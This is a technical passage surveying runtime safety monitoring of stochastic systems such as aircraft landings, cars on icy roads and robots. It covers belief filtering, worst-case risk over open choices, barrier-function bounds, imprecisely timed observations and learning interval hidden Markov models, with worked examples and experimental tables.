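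The weighting matters more when the sensor is noisy. In the landing example of Junges and colleagues, a maintenance vehicle starts on the right of the runway. Once the choices in the model are fixed, the vehicle is equally likely, one step later, to be still on the right or on the runway. The perception module then reports "runway", which it does with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is there and 1/3 if it is still at the side. These probabilities are in the ratio 9 to 4, so the belief is 9/13 for the runway and 4/13 for the side.

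The plane then comes closer, and the module reports that the vehicle is on the left. At this range the module is rarely wrong, so the probability that the vehicle is still on the runway drops to about 1 in 10,000. A set estimate based on the same three reports would still include the state in which the vehicle is on the runway and the plane is in the closest zone. A monitor that acted on the highest risk in the set would order a go-around, while one that used the belief would most likely allow the landing. But the belief depends on how the vehicle's choices were fixed, and a model that leaves them open allows many beliefs.

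### How a belief can go wrong

Filtering takes little more work than keeping a set of possible states. Junges and colleagues bound the work for one observation by the number of states times the number of transitions, but a program that calculates the normalising total only once needs just a single pass over the transitions. It stores one number per state. If these numbers are exact fractions, they gain digits as the trace grows. Junges and colleagues note that a monitor can instead use fixed-length numbers and round the probabilities up. The error still grows, but it can only make the estimated risk too high.

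Dropping very unlikely states also saves effort, but it is dangerous. After "dry" and five "icy" readings, the probability that the car is still on the ice is 9/1030, or less than 1%. Suppose the monitor rounds this to zero and the next reading is "dry". No state left in the belief is consistent with that reading, because a car in the field never returns. The exact filter would have shown that the car was on a dry stretch and in no danger. Junges and colleagues give another example in which such pruning makes the next observation appear impossible, and they conclude that the resulting error in the risk has no upper limit.

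A belief also needs accurate probabilities, because even a careful calculation gives misleading results if they are wrong. For the car whose sensor gives a distance of 8, suppose that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that all distances were equally likely before the reading. If the designer accepts a 1% risk of being outside the safe set, the car may drive at about 3.7, faster than the 3.5 that the set estimate allows.

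Suppose that the true standard deviation is 1. At a speed of 3.7, the probability that the car is outside the safe set is about 12%, twelve times what the designer accepted. The set estimate also loses its guarantee, because errors larger than 2 now occur. But at its lower speed of 3.5 the probability is only about 2%, so the wrong limit does less harm here than the wrong distribution.

The choice between the two estimates therefore depends partly on what engineers can establish about a sensor. A set estimate requires only a limit on the error, but a limit wide enough to cover rare failures may make the monitor raise many needless alarms. A belief can weight rare failures by their probability if there is enough data to estimate it. Skurka and colleagues take a middle course by using an HMM whose probabilities are intervals instead of single numbers.

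### Requirements that depend on the past

A belief over present states is not enough when a requirement concerns earlier events. *Runtime Verification for Stochastic Systems* (Wilcox, 2010), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supervised by Brian Williams, addresses this problem. Wilcox wanted to monitor formal requirements on cars and other machines with hidden, failing parts, and knew of no earlier work that monitored requirements about unobservable states.

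Her test case was part of a lane-keeping system that can steer a car to keep it in its lane. The requirement was that once the steering actuator had failed, the system must never again receive control. The model gives the actuator four modes: idle, actuating, broken and unknown. A broken actuator may start working again, so its present mode does not show whether it failed earlier.

Wilcox translated the requirement into an automaton with three states: no failure so far, a failure but no control granted since, and requirement already violated. The filter then tracks the probability of each pair of actuator mode and automaton state. To find the probability that the requirement still holds, the monitor adds up the probabilities of all pairs without a violation.

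Wilcox considered two other ways of combining the model with the requirement. One first calculates a belief over the actuator's modes, then uses it to update a separate belief over the automaton's states. This gives wrong answers because the mode and the automaton's state are connected. For example, an actuator that is broken now cannot belong to a run without failures. The other keeps the probability of every possible history. It is correct, but the number of histories grows exponentially, and her implementation ran out of memory after nine observations. The version with pairs processed 200,000 observations in 7.2 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time, or about 36 microseconds each.

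At the end of that sequence, which contained no sign of a fault, the monitor assigned a probability of 0.99997 to no failure and 0.00003 to a hidden failure without a violation. On the faulty sequences, it immediately reported a violation with 100% probability. These cases were easy because Wilcox defined a faulty sequence as one that fits only histories with a failure, so a set estimate could have detected the same failures. The experiment shows that the method is fast and works on clear evidence, but it does not test how accurate the probabilities are when the evidence is ambiguous.

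The model also had only 12 pairs of modes and automaton states. Update time grows with the square of the number of pairs, and Wilcox warns that a system with millions of states could be too slow to monitor this way.

The "unknown" mode accounts for failures that nobody has modelled. At each step the actuator can enter it from any other mode with probability 0.0001, and it is compatible with every reading. The filter therefore always has at least one possible state left, even when the readings contradict all the modelled modes. Ordinary readings keep the probability of the unknown mode low because the other modes predict them better.

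Wilcox also encountered requirements that a finite trace cannot violate. One example is the requirement that the system, once it has taken control, eventually steers the car back into its lane. Even after three hours outside the lane, a monitor could not report a violation, because the car might still return. She suggests replacing "eventually" with a time limit, such as three seconds, which is closer to what the designers need.

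### Continuous states and future danger

All these filters work on a finite list of states, but positions, speeds and angles vary continuously. Engineers can divide each quantity into small ranges, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large. Six quantities with 100 ranges each give a trillion states. Without this division, the filter's sums become integrals, which seldom have a simple solution.

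Feng, An and Xu (2026), in *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, avoid calculating the belief and only bound the probability of interest. In their model, the next state depends on the present state, the controller's command and a random disturbance with a known distribution. A reading states that the system is in a certain region at a certain time, much as the distance sensor places the car between 6 and 10 units from the wall. The aim is to find a guaranteed minimum for the probability that the system will never enter an unsafe region, given the readings so far. By the definition of conditional probability,

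P(safe | readings) = 1 − P(unsafe and readings) / P(readings)

The trace risk in the icy road example came from the same kind of division. After the readings "dry, icy, icy", the probability of both being off the road and getting these readings was 13/40, and the probability of getting the readings was 11/20, so the trace risk was 13/22. Both probabilities are hard to calculate exactly in a continuous system, but if the first is at most p and the second is at least q, the probability of safety given the readings is at least 1 − p/q.

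To find p, Feng and colleagues start with a barrier function, which assigns a number v(x) to every state x. This number is never negative and is at least 1 in the unsafe region. Outside that region, it must not increase on average in one step. These conditions make v(x) an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching the unsafe region from x. Suppose v is 0.2 at the start. Its average cannot rise above 0.2, and every run that enters the unsafe region counts for at least 1 in this average, so at most 20% of runs can enter it. At the design stage, a computer searches for a suitable polynomial v using semidefinite programming.

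The barrier function covers the time after the latest reading. To account for the readings, the monitor works backwards from the latest one to the start. At each step, it gives every state the average value of its possible successors. At each reading, it also sets the value of every state that contradicts the reading to zero. The highest value among the possible initial states is p. To find q, the monitor repeats the calculation, starting from 1 instead of v, and takes the lowest value among the initial states. Feng and colleagues call the resulting functions observation-aware.

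They tested the method on nine standard systems from control theory. Some had to stay safe for ever, and others had to reach a target without first entering the unsafe region. The design-stage calculation took 0.8 to 15 seconds on a laptop. Updates took at most 0.05 seconds with two readings, but 0.21 to 5.62 seconds with five.

| System | Minimum probability, no readings | Minimum probability, five readings | Time for the update with five readings |
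|---|---|---|---|
| lotka | 0.504 | 0.963 | 5.62 s |
| osc | 0.436 | 0.873 | 0.62 s |
| arch | 0.813 | 0.574 | 0.51 s |
| descent | 0.704 | 0.124 | 1.12 s |

With five readings instead of none, the guaranteed probability was higher in four of the nine systems and lower in the other five. Feng and colleagues attribute these changes to the path that each system actually took. Readings from a dangerous path should lower the guaranteed probability. But it can also fall because each additional reading makes the exact sequence of readings less probable, which reduces q and increases the effect of any excess in p. If p is too high by 0.01, the error lowers the guaranteed probability by 0.02 when q is 0.5, but by 0.2 when q is 0.05. The published results include only the bounds and the times, not the true probabilities, so they do not show how much of the fall from 0.704 to 0.124 reflects real danger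 and how much comes from a loose bound.

As long as the model is right, the estimated risk p/q is never lower than the true risk, so a loose bound may cause many needless alarms but does not make the monitor miss danger. Speed is a greater limitation. A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second could not wait 5.62 seconds for an update, although Feng and colleagues describe their updates as suitable for real-time use. Their method goes back to the start of the run at every update, whereas the forward filter needs only the previous belief and the new reading.

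The method also assumes that the system has not yet entered the unsafe region, because in practice people would notice if it had. Every reading must rule that region out. This assumption is reasonable for a collision, but not for the icy road, where the sensor gives the same reading whether the car is on the ice or in the field. A monitor for that car needs a filter to first estimate whether the accident has already happened.

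## Bounding the risk when some behaviour has no known probability

In the landing example, nobody knows how likely the driver of the maintenance vehicle is to cross the runway. Few airports have enough records of comparable landings to estimate this, and a figure from one airport may not hold at another. If an engineer wrote 5% into the model, every risk the monitor calculated would depend on that guess.

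Junges and colleagues therefore model the landing as an MDP, which leaves the driver's choices open. Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, traces the landing example to a challenge problem that Boeing provided for an assured autonomy programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

### The highest risk over all choices

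The landing model has two parts. The first describes the world, in which the plane is in one of three zones (far, near or very near) and the vehicle is to the right of the runway, on it or to the left. At the start, four actions are possible, one for each combination of whether the driver perceives the plane's progress and whether the driver receives a command to wait. The second part gives the probability of each report from the perception module for every zone and vehicle position. Junges and colleagues combine the two parts into a single MDP.

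A rule that settles all the open choices is called a scheduler. It may choose at random, and it may take into account everything that has happened so far, including what the monitor cannot see. Under a fixed scheduler σ, no choices remain and the trace risk is an ordinary weighted average. The monitor has to find the highest value that any scheduler can produce:

R(τ) = max over σ of Σ Pr(π | τ, σ) · r(last state of π)

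where the sum runs over all hidden histories π.

A single choice can greatly change the result. With the choices fixed as in the earlier filtering example, the probability that the vehicle was on the runway after the reports "right", "runway" and "left" was about 0.0001. The probability is about 0.029 under a scheduler that differs only in the action taken if the vehicle was still on the right at the second report. With a threshold of 1%, the monitor should raise an alarm in the second case but not in the first.

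A simpler example with invented numbers shows the calculation. The vehicle is on the runway one step later with probability 0.8 if the driver goes and 0.1 if the driver waits, because it may still roll forward. The sensor reports "on runway" with probability 0.9 when the vehicle is there and 0.2 when it is not. The dangerous state is the vehicle being on the runway, and the sensor has just reported "on runway".

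| Driver's choice | On the runway, reported there | Not on the runway, reported there | Risk after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.72/0.76 ≈ 0.95 |
| Waits | 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.09/0.27 ≈ 0.33 |

The monitor must use 0.95, the higher of the two risks in the table. If the driver chose by tossing a coin, the risk would be 0.79. Every other random mixture also gives a risk between the two values, so the monitor only has to consider definite choices.

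### Why the number of beliefs grows

After this report, a filter has to keep two beliefs instead of one, and each can split again at the next step. One belief can split into many because the driver knows where the vehicle is and may act differently in each position. If a belief covers ten states with two actions each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign an action to every state, and each may lead to a different belief. After two such steps, the filter could have more than a million beliefs.

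Many of these beliefs are unnecessary. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Risk is a weighted average, so a belief that mixes two others has a risk between theirs. The highest risk therefore always occurs at a corner of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. The filter can delete every belief that is not a corner of the hull. Junges and colleagues prove that this remains safe as the trace grows, because updating only the hull's corners produces all the corners of the next hull. In one of their small examples, three readings lead to six beliefs, five of which are corners.

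In some models, the number of beliefs grows exponentially even with pruning. Junges and colleagues construct a system with a start state and n pairs of states, each with a "high" and a "low" state. The system is equally likely to be in any pair, and an open choice determines whether it is in the high or the low state. All these states produce the same reading. The n independent choices give 2ⁿ beliefs, and pruning cannot remove any of them because none is a mixture of the others, just as no corner of a cube lies between other corners. With three pairs, the model has 7 states and the filter needs 8 beliefs. With twenty pairs, the model has 41 states and the filter needs more than a million beliefs.

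A filter cannot safely keep only the beliefs that currently carry a high risk, because a belief that looks harmless now may become the most dangerous one later. In an extended version of the example, later readings test the pairs one by one. A reading of "high 1" means that the system moves to a danger state if it was in the high state of the first pair, and to a harmless one if it was in the low state. With three pairs, there are eight beliefs, and each has a matching sequence of three readings. After that sequence, danger is certain under the matching belief and has a probability of at most 2/3 under the others. If the filter had deleted the matching belief, it would calculate a risk of at most 2/3 when the correct value is 1.

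### Unrolling the model and restarting

Junges and colleagues found a method that does not use beliefs. It calculates the highest risk for the trace the monitor has received, in time polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the trace.

If a state can produce several readings, the method first splits it into one state for each. It then unrolls the model by making a copy of every state for each reading in the trace. The copy of state s for the third reading represents being in s when that reading arrived. From the copies for the last reading, the model moves to an end state called "danger" with a probability equal to the state risk, and otherwise to "no danger". The method scales down risks above 1 beforehand so that they can serve as probabilities. Every copy whose reading contradicts the trace leads back to the start. The highest probability of eventually reaching "danger" in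 this new model equals the trace risk.

The restarts have the same effect as simulating the system many times, discarding every run that does not fit the trace and counting how many of the remaining runs end in danger. The icy-road trace "dry, icy, icy" provides a check. In one attempt, the car ends up off the road with probability 0.325 and on the ice with probability 0.225. With probability 0.45 it is on a dry stretch at the third reading, which contradicts the trace, so the attempt starts again. The probability x of eventually reaching danger therefore satisfies

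x = 0.325 + 0.45x

which gives x = 0.325/0.55 = 13/22, the same value as the filter's.

When there are choices, the method assumes the adversary takes the action that makes danger most likely. In the runway example, an attempt in which the driver goes ends in danger with probability 0.72 and restarts with probability 0.24. If the driver waits, these probabilities are 0.09 and 0.73. So x is the larger of 0.72 + 0.24x and 0.09 + 0.73x. The solution is again about 0.95, since waiting would give only 0.78 at that value.

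Restarting turns a conditional probability, which is a fraction, into the probability of reaching a target. Efficient MDP algorithms exist for this problem. They can compare the actions in each state separately, so for ten states with two actions each, one pass considers 20 actions instead of 1,024 combinations. A linear program, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints, can find the exact answer in polynomial time.

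This efficient method requires the designer to fix the state risk in advance, whereas a set of beliefs works with any definition of risk. The method's memory use also grows with every reading, even in the best case, because each reading adds a layer to the model.

Unlikely traces can also make approximate algorithms slow. These algorithms often start from a low estimate and improve it in repeated passes. On the icy road, substituting each estimate for x on the right-hand side gives 0.325, then 0.471, then 0.537, and the estimates soon approach 0.591. But if only one run in a million fits the trace, each substitution closes only a millionth of the remaining gap, so halving the gap takes about 700,000 substitutions. Long traces with noisy readings are often this unlikely, so a monitor may need an exact algorithm, even though exact algorithms are usually slower.

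### How the two methods performed

Junges and colleagues implemented both methods using Storm, an open-source model checker for probabilistic systems, and tested them on eight models. The Airport models are more detailed versions of the landing example, and the B version adds a sensor that switches at random between two hidden modes. In the Refuel models, a robot on a grid must not run out of battery, and the B version again has a two-mode sensor. In the Evade models, a robot must not collide with another robot.

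For each model, the researchers simulated 50 runs of up to 500 readings and resolved the open choices at random. The monitor ran on a single laptop core and had one second to calculate the risk after each reading. The table gives the number of runs in which each method met this limit for all 500 readings.

| Model | States | Transitions | Filtering with pruning | Unrolling, exact | Unrolling, approximate |
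|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport-A | 20,910 | 114,143 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport-B, small | 20,232 | 106,012 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport-B, large | 41,820 | 308,474 | 0 | 11 | 50 |
| Refuel-A | 45,073 | 2,431,691 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Refuel-B | 90,145 | 9,725,277 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Evade-I | 377,101 | 2,022,295 | 50 | 45 | 43 |
| Evade-V, small | 1,001 | 5,318 | 25 | 50 | 47 |
| Evade-V, large | 2,161 | 11,817 | 1 | 49 | 35 |

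The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. Filtering completed every run on Evade-I, the largest model, but only one run on the larger version of Evade-V, which has less than a hundredth as many states. In Evade-I the monitor sees everything except the other robot's intended direction, so at most four states fitted any trace. In Evade-V it sees the other robot only within a limited range, and many more positions remain possible. Filtering works well when few states fit the trace or when the choices hardly affect the belief, as in Airport-A and Refuel-A.

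Filtering completed 226 of the 400 runs with pruning but only 16 without it. Exact unrolling completed 351 and approximate unrolling 375. The unrolled models were also much smaller than their worst-case size. For Airport-A with 500 readings, a full set of copies would contain more than 10 million states, but the monitor needed only 1,075 on average because most states could not have produced the trace.

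Approximate unrolling was usually the fastest method. On Evade-I, it took an average of 0.5 seconds to process all 500 readings, compared with 5.1 seconds for filtering and 22.4 seconds for exact unrolling. But it failed in more of the Evade runs than exact unrolling did, which fits its weakness on unlikely traces. Filtering's updates do not slow down merely because the trace is long.

These times leave out runs that had already exceeded the limit, so they describe the easier cases. One second is also a generous limit for a moving vehicle, and exact unrolling took up to 0.9 seconds for a single reading on Evade-I. The results show that worst-case monitoring is feasible for models with many thousands of states, but an engineer would still have to test both methods on their own model and computer.

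### Readings with uncertain times

Open choices can also represent uncertainty about the time of an observation. Suppose a machine part breaks at a rate of 0.1 per hour and nobody repairs it. An inspector found it working at some time between hour 1 and hour 3, and it is now hour 5. If the inspection was at hour 1, the probability that the part has broken since then is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 0.33. If it was at hour 3, the probability is about 0.18. Without the exact time, a monitor that must not underestimate the risk has to use 0.33.

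The earliest time is the worst in this example, but in a system with repairs the probability can rise and fall, so the worst time may lie anywhere in the interval. *CTMCs with Imprecisely Timed Observations* (Badings, Volk and colleagues, 2024) presents the first method for the general problem. It models systems as continuous-time Markov chains, which change state at random moments instead of in fixed steps. The method treats every possible time of a reading as an action in an MDP and sends states that contradict a reading back to the start, as in the landing example. Since an interval contains infinitely many times, the method groups them into short periods and calculates bounds on the probabilities within each. It then splits the periods that matter most until the upper and lower bounds on the risk are close together.

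The upper bound is too cautious because of one difference from the landing example. A driver knows where the vehicle is and can act accordingly, but an inspection took place at one particular time, whether or not the part was broken. A scheduler that assigns different times to different hidden states therefore describes something that could not have happened. Badings and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that excludes such schedulers, so they allow them when calculating the upper bound. For the lower bound, they use only schedulers that assign the same time to every hidden state.

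The resulting bounds were often close. For a 74-state model of a system that can fail, the worst-case failure probability was between 0.962 and 0.964 for one set of readings and between 0.071 and 0.072 for another. In a 120-state model of two queues, the bounds were further apart, at 0.130 and 0.163. The calculations took between about 10 and 49 minutes, although most of the improvement came early. This may be fast enough for planning maintenance on a machine inspected monthly, but it is far too slow for a moving vehicle. Badings and colleagues leave real-time monitoring to future work.

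### Does assuming the worst cause too many alarms?

Skurka and colleagues point out that the balance between needless alarms and missed dangers depends heavily on what information the monitor has about the uncertainty. A monitor that takes the highest risk over all choices favours alarms. In the runway example, suppose the sensor reports that the runway is clear. If the driver waited, the risk is 0.01/0.73, or about 1.4%. If the driver went, it is 0.08/0.24, or 33%. With a threshold of 5%, the monitor must raise an alarm after this report. It must also raise one after the report "on runway", so it would order a go-around whatever the sensor reported. If drivers go in only one landing in a hundred, the risk after a "clear" report is about 1.5%, and nearly all these go-arounds are needless.

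A proof that the monitor is correct would not reveal this problem, because the trace risk relative to the MDP is 33% and the alarm is correct by that measure. Further "clear" reports would not bring the highest risk below 33% if the model allows the driver to set off at any step and a vehicle on the runway to stay there.

The highest risk can also come from a choice that is not dangerous in itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the vehicle is on the runway, where its warning light is always on. Otherwise it is waiting at the side, where the driver may have the light on or off. The plane's camera always detects a light that is on, and mistakenly reports one in 10% of cases when it is off. If waiting drivers leave their lights on, a reported light gives no information about where the vehicle is, and the risk stays at 10%. If they switch them off, a reported light raises the risk to 0.1/(0.1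 + 0.09), or 53%. The monitor has to use 53%, even though a report of a light was certain in the first case and had a probability of only 19% in the second, because the method does not take into account how well each scheduler predicted the readings.

The case for assuming the worst is that any average over the choices needs probabilities that nobody has. A monitor built on a guess of 1% would miss real dangers on a day when confused instructions sent many drivers across the runway. The highest risk is a valid bound for every driver the model allows. Many verdicts would be the same without this assumption. With a threshold of 1%, the monitor in the runway example would raise an alarm after a "clear" report even if the driver were known to have waited. The choices matter only when the threshold lies between the lowest and the highest risk. Engineers can find the lowest risk with the same construction,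 by calculating the highest probability of reaching "no danger" and subtracting it from 1. They can then count how many alarms in simulated runs depend on the choices alone.

Junges and colleagues measured computing time and model size in their experiments, but did not count needless alarms. Assuming the worst probably adds few alarms in Airport-A and Refuel-A, where the choices hardly affected the belief. For the other models, the number of needless alarms it adds is unknown.

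Where that drawback is too serious, engineers can restrict the choices in the model instead of guessing a single probability. A barrier at the stop line, for example, may justify removing some actions. Engineers can also use partial knowledge of how often drivers go. If records showed that drivers go in at most 5% of landings, the highest risk after a "clear" report would fall from 33% to about 2%, which is below the 5% threshold. Skurka and colleagues use probability intervals to set limits of this kind.

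## Learning the probabilities from data and allowing for error

Forward filtering and worst-case monitoring both take the model's probabilities as given. Engineers usually have to estimate these from recorded or simulated runs, and the estimates contain errors. Suppose a tester records the icy-road car leaving a dry stretch 20 times. If the true probability of sliding off the road at that step is 0.1, there is a 12% chance that the records contain no slides. A tester who used the observed frequency would then set the probability to zero, and the monitor would report no risk after "dry, icy", where the correct value is 0.1.

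An MDP leaves the step completely open, which would waste the data. If the probability of a slide were 1/2, the chance of seeing twenty steps without one would be about one in a million, so twenty such steps make that value almost impossible. Skurka and colleagues therefore give each probability a range, which narrows as data come in.

### A range for every probability

An interval hidden Markov model (interval HMM) has a lower and an upper limit for each starting and transition probability. It represents the set of all ordinary HMMs that have the same states and probabilities within these limits. The sensor's probabilities have no such limits. To learn these probabilities as well, Skurka and colleagues split each state into one copy per possible reading, so that a sensor error becomes part of a transition.

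For a given trace, each HMM in the set yields its own trace risk, and the monitor outputs the highest:

M(τ) = max over all H in the set of R_H(τ)

Skurka and colleagues compare this output with that of the ideal monitor, which has the smallest average squared error. After "dry, icy" the actual risk is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9, so an estimate m has an average squared error of 0.1(1 − m)² + 0.9m², which is smallest at m = 0.1. The same calculation works for any trace, so the ideal monitor for a known HMM outputs the trace risk.

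The interval monitor is cautious, meaning that it never estimates a lower risk than the ideal monitor, provided the true HMM belongs to the set. The monitor takes the maximum trace risk over all the HMMs in the set, and this maximum cannot be smaller than the trace risk of the true HMM. The proof fails if even one relevant probability lies outside its interval.

Skurka and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a three-state example. The start state always produces the reading "blue". From there, the system moves to a harmless state with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, or to a bad state with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Both of these states produce "orange". The harmless state never leads directly to the bad one, and the system never leaves the bad state. The state risk is the probability of being in the bad state now or one step later. It is 0 for the harmless state, 1 for the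 bad state and at most 0.3 for the start state.

After "blue, orange", the system is in either the harmless state or the bad state, and the reading doesn't show which. The trace risk is the probability that the system has moved to the bad state, which is estimated to be between 0.1 and 0.3. The monitor reports the upper bound, 0.3, which is twice the true risk if the actual probability is 0.15 and too low if it is 0.35.

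Further readings can widen the range. From the harmless state, the system either stays there or returns to the start, each with probability 1/2. If p is the probability of the first move to the bad state, the risk after "blue, orange, orange" is p / (p + (1 − p)/2), which is 0.18 for p = 0.1 and 0.46 for p = 0.3. The risk therefore has a range of 0.28, while p has a range of 0.2.

To find the maximum risk in larger models, Skurka and colleagues turn the interval HMM into an MDP in which an adversary chooses the probabilities within their limits. The highest risk always occurs at an extreme choice, such as 0.7 and 0.3 for the start state. The restart construction for MDPs then finds this maximum in polynomial time. The construction makes a separate copy of each state for every reading, so the adversary may set the same probability to 0.1 at one step and 0.3 at another, which no single HMM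 would allow. This extra freedom can only raise the estimated risk, so the estimate remains conservative.

### Narrowing the ranges with data

Engineers first list the states and the possible moves between them, using knowledge such as the laws of motion. They give each uncertain move a probability interval from ε to 1 − ε, for some small ε, which assumes almost nothing about its probability. They then collect runs in which the true states are visible, although the finished monitor will have to work from observations alone. Collecting these runs normally requires a simulator, because the real machine's sensors would not reveal the true states.

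The update rule comes from Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, who used it to learn models for decision-making. Suppose the new data show the system leaving a state N times, and moving to a particular next state in k of them. The interval's limits become

lower′ = (n · lower + k) / (n + N)

upper′ = (n · upper + k) / (n + N)

The number n is the strength of the current interval, measured in observations. It grows by N after each update, so later data move the limits less.

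On the icy road, the car slides off an icy stretch with probability 1/4. Suppose the interval for this probability starts at roughly 0 to 1 with strength 10, and 8 of the first 40 recorded steps from ice are slides. The interval then becomes 8/50 to 18/50, or 0.16 to 0.36.

Each interval has two strengths, which Suilen and colleagues initially set to 5 and 10. The method normally uses the larger one, but switches to the smaller one if the observed frequencies contradict the current intervals. The smaller strength gives the new data more weight, so an interval distorted by misleading early data recovers sooner.

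Suilen and colleagues also cap the strengths, so that old data never outweigh new data completely. In one test, they swapped the probabilities of a system partway through learning. Only the intervals with this cap led to the best decisions both before and after the swap. A monitor for a machine whose brakes or sensors wear out would need something similar, but its intervals would never settle.

### How often the true value falls outside

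These intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true probability, which the proof of caution requires. Suilen and colleagues say that an interval may miss it for a time and that the method corrects itself later. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) likewise notes that a model learned this way need not include the true one.

A calculation for the icy stretch, assuming a strength of 10 and a single batch of data, shows how serious the gap can be. The last column uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, to give the width of an interval that contains the true value with a probability of at least 95%.

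| Recorded steps from ice | Width of the learned interval | Chance that it contains 1/4 | Width of the Hoeffding interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.20 | 82% | 0.43 |
| 400 | 0.024 | 42% | 0.14 |
| 4,000 | 0.0025 | 14% | 0.043 |

As the number of observations N grows, the learned interval becomes less likely to contain the true value, because its width shrinks in proportion to 1/N while the random error in an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N.

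In practice this does less harm than the percentages suggest. After 4,000 steps the typical error is only about 0.007, so a limit that misses the true value is still close to it. The wide starting interval also gives extra protection against rare dangers, because it raises the upper limit. If the true probability of a slide were 1%, the upper limit after 400 steps would typically be about 3.4%, and it would exceed 1% even if the data contained no slide.

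Suilen and colleagues also tested Hoeffding intervals, which provide the missing guarantee but are wider, particularly in large models, where the permitted chance of error has to cover all transitions together. With 5,557 transitions, the size of one of the airport models below, the interval for 400 steps would widen from 0.14 to about 0.25. A monitor that took the highest risk over such ranges would raise many more needless alarms. In Suilen and colleagues' decision problems, learning with the linearly updating intervals led to the best policy at least as early as the alternatives did, and the predictions were conservative with some exceptions.

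### Sampling where the risk is uncertain

Ordinary runs produce very little data about rare situations. After a thousand simulated landings, the intervals for routine approaches may be narrow while those for a vehicle stalled on the runway are still almost as wide as they were initially. Skurka and colleagues therefore test the model as they learn it and direct further sampling to where it is weak.

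Each round begins with a set of traces sampled from the system. For every trace, the program calculates the lowest and highest risk the current interval HMM allows. In the three-state example, the trace "blue, orange" has a risk interval from 0.1 to 0.3, a width of 0.2. If the average width over all traces is below a stopping threshold, learning ends. Otherwise, the program selects the traces whose intervals are too wide.

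For each selected trace, the method takes an initial part, picks a hidden state that the system could be in at that point, and starts new simulations from there. The new runs narrow the nearby intervals, and the next round includes the traces with wide intervals again, along with new ones. Skurka and colleagues also tried a version that first determines whether the uncertainty lies mainly in how the system reached its present state or in what may happen next, but it performed only marginally better.

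Skurka and colleagues call this conformance testing, but the stopping test measures only how much the HMMs in the set disagree with each other. It does not compare them with the true risk, so narrow intervals that miss the true risk would pass. The test also uses an average, so a few traces may still have wide risk intervals when learning stops. Those traces will tend to produce alarms, because the monitor reports the upper end of the interval.

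If the learned model has the same states as the true HMM, every interval provably converges to the exact probability as the number of sampled runs tends to infinity, for any batch size. The highest and lowest risks then converge to the trace risk, and the monitor approaches the ideal one. This also holds with directed sampling if the stopping threshold is zero.

The theorem covers only the limit, so the monitor's estimate may be below the ideal one while it converges. Its assumption about the states is also hard to meet. A driver's intention or a sensor's hidden fault mode may affect what happens next, but engineers can include it only if they know it exists. They must also list every possible move, because any move they omit keeps a probability of zero however much data they collect.

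### How close the learned monitors came

Skurka and colleagues tested the method on six models, including airport and evade models similar to those Junges and colleagues used, and a snakes-and-ladders game as a simple check. They repeated the learning ten times for each method and tested the monitors on 500 traces, or 200 for the two largest models.

| Model | Trace length | Horizon of the risk | States | Transitions |
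|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and ladders | 15 | 5 | 101 | 502 |
| evadeV-5-3 | 10 | 20 | 1,001 | 3,878 |
| evadeV-6-3 | 12 | 20 | 2,161 | 8,667 |
| airport-A-7-10-10 | 15 | 25 | 1,170 | 5,557 |
| airport-A-7-40-20 | 125 | 35 | 10,760 | 56,577 |
| airport-B-7-40-20 | 125 | 35 | 21,520 | 152,170 |

Four of the models also had a coarse version that hid some of the system's variables from the learner. The convergence theorem does not apply to the coarse versions.

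The comparison included two monitors that learn from data without a system model. One uses regression, and the other combines a neural network with conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating predictions. Both received as many samples as the interval method.

Skurka and colleagues calculated the monitor's false-negative and false-positive rates for every alarm threshold from 0 to 1. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous runs in which the monitor raised no alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe runs in which it raised one. These rates depend on the runs themselves, so even the ideal monitor makes errors. When each rate is plotted against the threshold, the area under its curve is the average rate over all thresholds.

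A monitor that estimates a risk of 0.3 raises an alarm at every threshold below 0.3, which is 30% of the range. The false-positive area is therefore the average risk estimate on safe runs, and 1 minus the false-negative area is the average estimate on dangerous runs. For airport-A-7-10-10, the ideal monitor has a false-negative area of 0.725 and a false-positive area of 0.164, so its average risk estimate is 0.275 on dangerous runs and 0.164 on safe ones. These averages are close because the sensor readings give little information about collisions up to 25 steps ahead.

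A smaller false-negative area is not always better, since a monitor that always outputs 1 would have a false-negative area of 0. A good cautious monitor should have a false-negative area slightly below the ideal and a false-positive area slightly above its own ideal. The table gives the false-negative area followed by the false-positive area.

| Monitor | airport-A-7-10-10 | Coarse airport-A-7-10-10 | Coarse snakes and ladders |
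|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.725 / 0.164 | 0.713 / 0.167 | 0.689 / 0.043 |
| Interval HMM | 0.713 / 0.174 | 0.675 / 0.197 | 0.671 / 0.053 |
| Regression | 0.748 / 0.165 | 0.754 / 0.172 | 0.866 / 0.063 |
| Conformal prediction | 0.383 / 0.503 | 0.317 / 0.591 | 0.506 / 0.493 |

On airport-A-7-10-10, the interval monitor overstated the risk by about 0.01 on average, in both safe and dangerous runs. Regression understated the risk in dangerous runs. Its error was small on the airport models but large on coarse snakes and ladders, where its estimates averaged 0.134 and the ideal monitor's averaged 0.311. On coarse snakes and ladders, the conformal monitor's estimates averaged 0.494 in dangerous runs and 0.493 in safe ones, so on average it didn't distinguish between them. Skurka and colleagues attribute the conformal monitor's poor results to the fact that it was designed for systems without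 random behaviour.

Unlike the other two monitors, which trained once on a fixed data set, the interval method also started from a list of states and possible moves and could choose where to sample next. The results show how much these advantages help when engineers have them, but they are less informative about systems whose states nobody can list.

### Do the intervals earn their cost?

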